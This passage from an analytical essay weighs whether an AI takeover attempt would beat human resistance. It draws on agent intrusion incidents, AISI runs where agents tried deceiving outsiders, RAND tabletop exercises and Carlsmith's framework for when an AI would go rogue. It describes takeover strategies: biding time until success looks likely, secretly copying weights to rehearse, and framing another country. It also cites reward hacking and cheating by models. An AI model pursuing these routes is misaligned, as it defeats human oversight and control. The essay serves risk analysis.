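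The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data.

Hugging Face's staff relied heavily on AI to respond to the attack, which was unlike anything the company had handled before. The company uses a language model to pick out the security signals that matter, and SecurityBrief UK reports that connecting these signals revealed the intrusion. The staff then used AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

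An agent can therefore get past the defences of a real company that wasn't expecting it, and the company can still detect it and respond. We can't tell from these two incidents how often either happens. To calculate a success rate, we would need to know the total number of attempts, including unnoticed failures and successes.

Suppose agents try to break into a hundred companies. Sixty attempts fail unnoticed, thirty succeed unnoticed, and ten succeed but are discovered. The true success rate is 40%, and defenders discover a quarter of the successful attacks. But if only the ten discovered attacks are on the public record, it will look as if every attack succeeds and defenders discover every one.

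Agents acted against outsiders in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, but this measures how often they tried, not how often they would succeed if they did. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they aren't 19 separate tests of whether people can resist. In some runs, a faulty instruction had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI warns that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This also measures only attempts, and the simulations didn't test whether the real people an agent would have to deceive would refuse.

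## What the evidence implies for a takeover attempt

A sceptic who rejects premise 3, the claim that zero-shot success carries over to tasks in which people resist, has to believe three things about a takeover attempt: that people would actively resist it, that their resistance would adapt in time to matter, and that the AI would not adapt as well as they did. Someone who gives each of these a 70% chance if the earlier ones hold should give all three together only about a 34% chance.

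A takeover could still fail if one of these beliefs were false. In the military cyber exercise, strong passwords and other fixed protections stopped an attacker even though the defender was mostly working in the wrong places. But there is little evidence on adaptation. Lawfare, reviewing a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on human extinction from AI, called it an open question whether a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

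### Whether people would resist

The simplest reason to expect resistance is that almost everyone would lose if an AI seized control. People who noticed a takeover happening would therefore have a strong reason to unite, whereas civil wars divide people because some of them hope to gain.

People might not notice a takeover attempt, or might not see it as something to fight. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this case. MIRI wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, though the essay gives only its author's views. He expects people to hand over control of the economy and infrastructure willingly, because companies connect the best AI they can get to anything that makes money or saves lives. An AI strong enough to threaten humanity would then probably be running much of the economy already.

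He imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that checks every recommendation, while the other follows its AI blindly. If the AIs are better than human traders, the second firm can make far more trades and earn far more money, so cautious firms lose out to reckless ones even if everybody would prefer caution.

Taking control back from AI would mean giving up large benefits. If AI helps a hospital save two hundred lives a week instead of one hundred, removing it means a hundred more patients die every week. The essay compares this to 1931, when the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in tribute to Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and the country instead dimmed its lights voluntarily for one minute. Shutting down AI would do more harm than that blackout and would need agreement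 between rival governments, so the essay calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option.

If this is right, the AI would mostly be working with partners, so success on cooperative tasks would be more relevant than success against opponents. It would also get years of practice. An AI that already ran power grids and supply chains would have practised most of what it needed to keep running them, which also undermines premise 1. But it would not have practised using that control against people's wishes, which is when they would be most likely to object.

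The essay is most convincing about a shutdown of everything at once, which would need wide agreement. Much resistance doesn't need that. The maintainer who rejected an agent's malicious code in July 2026 didn't have to persuade a government, and a bank can disconnect one system without asking other banks. But local resistance may only shift the attack elsewhere, as it did on the practice network with a single defended machine.

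### Whether resistance would adapt in time

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, an American research organisation. About fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials. In each two-hour exercise, a group played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

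The players wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan if China was behind the attack, but they wanted China's help in locking down networks if a rogue AI was. They thought it would be very hard to do both. An AI that could make its attack look like China's might therefore gain time and also lead the people who should be resisting it to fight each other.

Players also thought that the government had little ability to shut down selected systems, and that nobody had planned how to do it. But they found some measures that would help regardless of who was behind the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached.

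*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France had similar trouble with a different crisis. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional, government-funded AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. The policymakers spent time debating whether this was a national crisis. They relied on the developer for information about its model's risks, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help.

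These exercises don't show how well governments would do over several months. The designers also made the crises hard. In the American story, the agents had spread around the world before the players knew what they were. But when players said the government had no plan, they meant the real government, and some of them had worked at its highest levels. On this evidence, a government's first response to an AI takeover could easily be slow or aimed at the wrong opponent.

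Machines can respond faster than people. The AI defenders in the cyber ranges usually finished their first repairs within minutes. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* raises the possibility that people would lose if they limited their own AIs to simple, predictable instructions while a rogue AI acted at superhuman speed. It discusses Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", roughly the idea that AIs that reliably serve people could fight for control as effectively as a rogue AI.

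Faster resistance may therefore require people to trust AI with more of their defence. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* distinguishes a single AI that could take over alone from a group that could do so together. AIs that guard against one another might prevent a lone takeover but make a joint one possible. The essay suggests keeping them from communicating in ways that people can't monitor, but describes this as likely to be difficult with highly superintelligent systems.

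The time between attempts matters too. If two AIs escape in different countries six months apart, people may have dealt with the first by the time the second escapes, but they might not cope if the escapes came a few days apart. The essay also points out that a visible attempt could encourage other AIs to join in, either because they expect it to succeed or because its failure would leave them worse off. Several attempts could then come close together without anyone planning it.

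People would at least know a lot about their opponent, because they can run copies of an AI and look for weaknesses, as Go researchers did with frozen copies of KataGo. But the developer would have most of this knowledge, and officials in the European exercises had no independent way to check what the developer told them. The American players wanted to know what the rogue AI was trying to do, but it wouldn't communicate with them.

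### Whether the AI would adapt as well

Current agents sometimes keep going when an opponent disrupts their plans. The attacker in the company cyber exercise got around its defender, while the attacker in the military exercise and the agent that tried to deceive a software maintainer kept trying but failed. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and their different outcomes may be due more to the defences than to the agents' ability to plan.

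The evidence about learning during a contest is also mixed. GLM-5.3 learned well from replays in AAArena, but its opponents were fixed programs. In CodeClash both sides could learn, but most of the models, which date from 2025, learned poorly. To compare how fast models and people learn, we'd need a current leading model to compete over many rounds against people who were also improving, and neither test did this.

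Developers could give AI systems more practice by training them on tasks with opponents, such as attacking defended networks or negotiating with people who want to mislead them. Many customers would pay for those skills. An AI trained this way would have experience with opponents who resist it, though it would still have no practice at takeover as a whole.

KataGo's history suggests that this kind of training has limits. KataGo learned to handle particular versions of the ring attack without learning the general idea. A language model might generalise better, since it can read an explanation of a trick as well as practise against it. The stronger models in GENSTRAT exploited an opponent almost perfectly when given a description of its strategy, but we don't know from this whether they could work out the general idea from a few defeats of their own.

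If an AI ran as many copies, a copy that learned something could quickly share it by sending the others a note. But the copies would tend to have the same weaknesses, so a method that fooled one would probably fool many. People vary more, which makes them slower to coordinate but harder to defeat with a single trick.

The sceptic's claim that AI adapts poorly therefore has some support today, but that support will probably weaken, because it depends on flaws in particular models that developers have commercial reasons to fix.

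### Neither side has rehearsed

People haven't practised resisting an AI takeover either, so if lack of practice makes an AI clumsy, it should make them clumsy too. In the generated card games, both sides were new to the game and the best models played very well. Anyone who argues that an AI would fail for lack of practice has to give some reason to think that inexperience would hurt the AI more than the people resisting it.

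People have practice dealing with related threats, including hackers, fraudsters and hostile governments. An AI will have read about those conflicts, but reading about a conflict is different from taking part in one. People can also rehearse openly, while an AI would have to rehearse a takeover in secret. The RAND exercises, for example, were crude rehearsals, and their organisers published the lessons.

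An AI might be able to practise before a takeover attempt by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an unmonitored computer. It could practise there against a simulation of a company's network, provided it had enough computing power and the simulation was accurate. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments improve the security of model weights.

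In a first encounter, the side that had prepared in secret would have an advantage. An AI might have read a company's internal messages for a year before the staff realised they had an opponent, and it could choose when to start. But developers might have spent the same year studying copies of the AI, in which case the AI would be the one facing a prepared opponent. We can't infer which side is better prepared just from knowing that neither has been through a takeover before.

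If an AI and the people opposing it were equally inexperienced, the side already in control would have the advantage, because it would keep control if both sides blundered and nothing changed. People are in control at present, so they would need only a stalemate to stay there. If they had already handed over control in the way that MIRI's essay describes, a stalemate would leave the AI in charge.

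### What failed attempts would teach

Sceptics can also answer the symmetry argument by arguing that if a first attempt failed, people would study it, close the gaps and be better prepared for the next one. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* is about the dangers of having only one try, but it also says that people could catch AIs attempting to take over and learn from that.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and a failure doesn't prevent further attempts. If five attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

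$$1-0.8^5\approx 67\%$$

Now suppose that defenders learn enough from each failure to halve the chance of the next attempt. The five chances are 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls to

$$1-0.8\times0.9\times0.95\times0.975\times0.9875\approx 34\%$$

The attacker may learn from the same failures, so the table also includes cases in which it does.

| What happens after each failure | Chance on the fifth attempt | Chance of at least one success in five |
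|---|---|---|
| Neither side learns | 20% | 67% |
| Defenders learn, and the chance halves | 1.25% | 34% |
| Both learn, and the chance falls by a quarter | 6.3% | 48% |
| Both learn equally fast, and the chance stays the same | 20% | 67% |
| The attacker learns faster, and the chance rises by a quarter | 49% | 87% |

If the chance of success halves with each attempt, even an AI that tried forever would have only about a 35% chance of succeeding. If the chance falls by a quarter each time, the limit is about 57%. But if the AI learns as fast as the defenders, it will almost certainly succeed eventually, as long as people never stop it from trying again. In a long conflict, how fast the AI learns relative to the defenders therefore matters more than its chance of success on the first attempt.

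Repeated attempts may also be less independent than this. Suppose the defences have a 20% chance of containing a hole the AI can use, and the AI can't succeed without one. The first attempt again has a 20% chance of success, but if it fails, four more attempts of the same kind won't help.

The halving depends on people recognising a failed attempt for what it is. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such warnings are unlikely to be clear, and that there have already been plenty. They mention an OpenAI model that hacked its way to winning a capture-the-flag challenge, and Claude models that cheated on coding problems. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that many people are waiting for more evidence partly because the harms from AI so far are much smaller than those they are being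 asked to imagine.

The response to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to this worry. According to The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), "barely anyone treated it as a scandal." But that opinion piece appeared about three weeks after Hugging Face announced the break-in, which is too early to judge what governments and companies learned. Security staff can also close a gap without public outcry, so a muted reaction doesn't mean that defences stayed the same.

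### An AI that waits

Those who believe premise 3 can reply that a cautious AI would cooperate until it was confident of success, so people would get no practice at resisting it.

In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses this choice by comparing an AI's best option for seizing power with its best option that doesn't involve going rogue. Besides the chance of success, he considers four factors: how satisfied the AI would be if it didn't go rogue (*S*), how much it wants what it would gain (*A*, for ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it (*I*, for inhibition), and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt (*F*, for failure aversion).

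If *p* is the chance of success and we measure everything on one scale, a simple version of his framework says that going rogue is worthwhile when

$$p(A-I)-(1-p)F>S,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{S+F}{A-I+F}$$

Carlsmith's example is an employee who thinks she has a 50% chance of stealing $10 million from her company and getting away with it. She'd have to lie and spend her life on the run. In numbers invented for illustration, keeping her job is worth 0, getting away with the theft is worth 7 (10 for the money minus 3 for her dislike of lying and stealing), and getting caught is worth −12. She should steal only if her chance of success is above 12/19, or about 63%, so at 50% she stays honest. If she expects to lose her job anyway and rates that future at −8, the threshold drops to 4/19, or about 21%.

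Resistance can therefore deter an attempt even if it might not defeat one. If defenders reduce an AI's chance of success from 80% to 50%, an AI with the employee's original preferences would no longer want to try. Lack of practice would have a similar effect if the AI knew how unpractised it was. But an AI that expected its developers to replace it, and cared about that, might accept much worse odds.

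Carlsmith contrasts this with the classic picture of a superintelligent AI that can take over easily in many ways. Such an AI has little reason to fear failure, and if it dislikes one route to power, it can probably find another, so even a mild preference for power could be enough to motivate an attempt. Its other motives matter much more when success is uncertain or the routes are few. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of the argument, doubts that the calculation would favour people if an AI were capable enough to play a central part in building its successors.

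Waiting also has risks for the AI. Suppose its chance of success is 20% now and will rise to 60% in four years. If people have a 10% chance each year of discovering or replacing it, its overall chance from waiting is 0.9<sup>4</sup> × 60%, or about 39%, so waiting is better. If the yearly risk is 25%, its overall chance from waiting falls to about 19%, slightly worse than trying now. Frequent testing and replacement of models could therefore push a hostile AI into an early attempt, but its chance of success would still be low.

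If there are many AI systems, some may misjudge their chances. If each of a hundred hostile systems had an independent 2% chance of badly overrating itself, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. The most overconfident would tend to attack first, and people would learn from those attacks what a more cautious AI wanted to keep from them. But copies of the same model would probably make similar mistakes, so a hundred copies wouldn't count as a hundred independent systems.

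People might also respond to a careless AI attacker by designing defences around its mistakes, and these could fail against an AI that avoided those mistakes. Similarly, in Go, an adversary trained against one version of KataGo did much worse against another. General improvements, such as better monitoring, should be more useful against both AIs.

### Where the analogies are weakest

The Go program KataGo is a counterexample to the general claim that a system with superhuman average ability can't have a gross weakness. But we can only conclude by analogy that a future language model would have an equally bad weakness and that people would find it in time. Evidence from hacking applies more directly to one part of a takeover, which might well involve breaking into networks. It still applies only by analogy to the rest, such as keeping control of a country whose people refuse to cooperate.

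Contests usually have known rules, and the models in GENSTRAT were given a list of legal moves. In a takeover attempt, people resisting the AI could do things nobody had listed in advance, such as cutting a cable, arresting an accomplice or changing the law, and the AI could do things they hadn't expected either. ARC-AGI-3 hides its rules from the player, but doesn't change them to stop the player winning. The strong results in new games therefore show that models can reason well about moves they know to be possible, but are much weaker evidence that a model could anticipate moves nobody had described.

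Most of the games also have exactly two sides. A takeover attempt would involve governments, companies and probably other AI systems, with interests that partly conflict, so the guarantee that protects an equilibrium player in a two-player zero-sum game wouldn't apply. An AI could exploit those divisions, as the confusion over China in the American exercises suggests, but one of the other AIs might report it. Diplomacy is closer to this situation, but Cicero's opponents didn't know they were facing a program.

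The lack of a clear score may be the most serious difference for claims about learning. GLM-5.3 used ratings and replays to improve its programs, and it did worse without the replays. During a takeover attempt, an AI might not know whether a step had worked, since people who had discovered it could keep quiet while they prepared a response. People could also misread the situation. If an AI gained control by running things well, profits would rise and hospitals would save more patients, so the usual measures would look good while people lost the ability to take back control.
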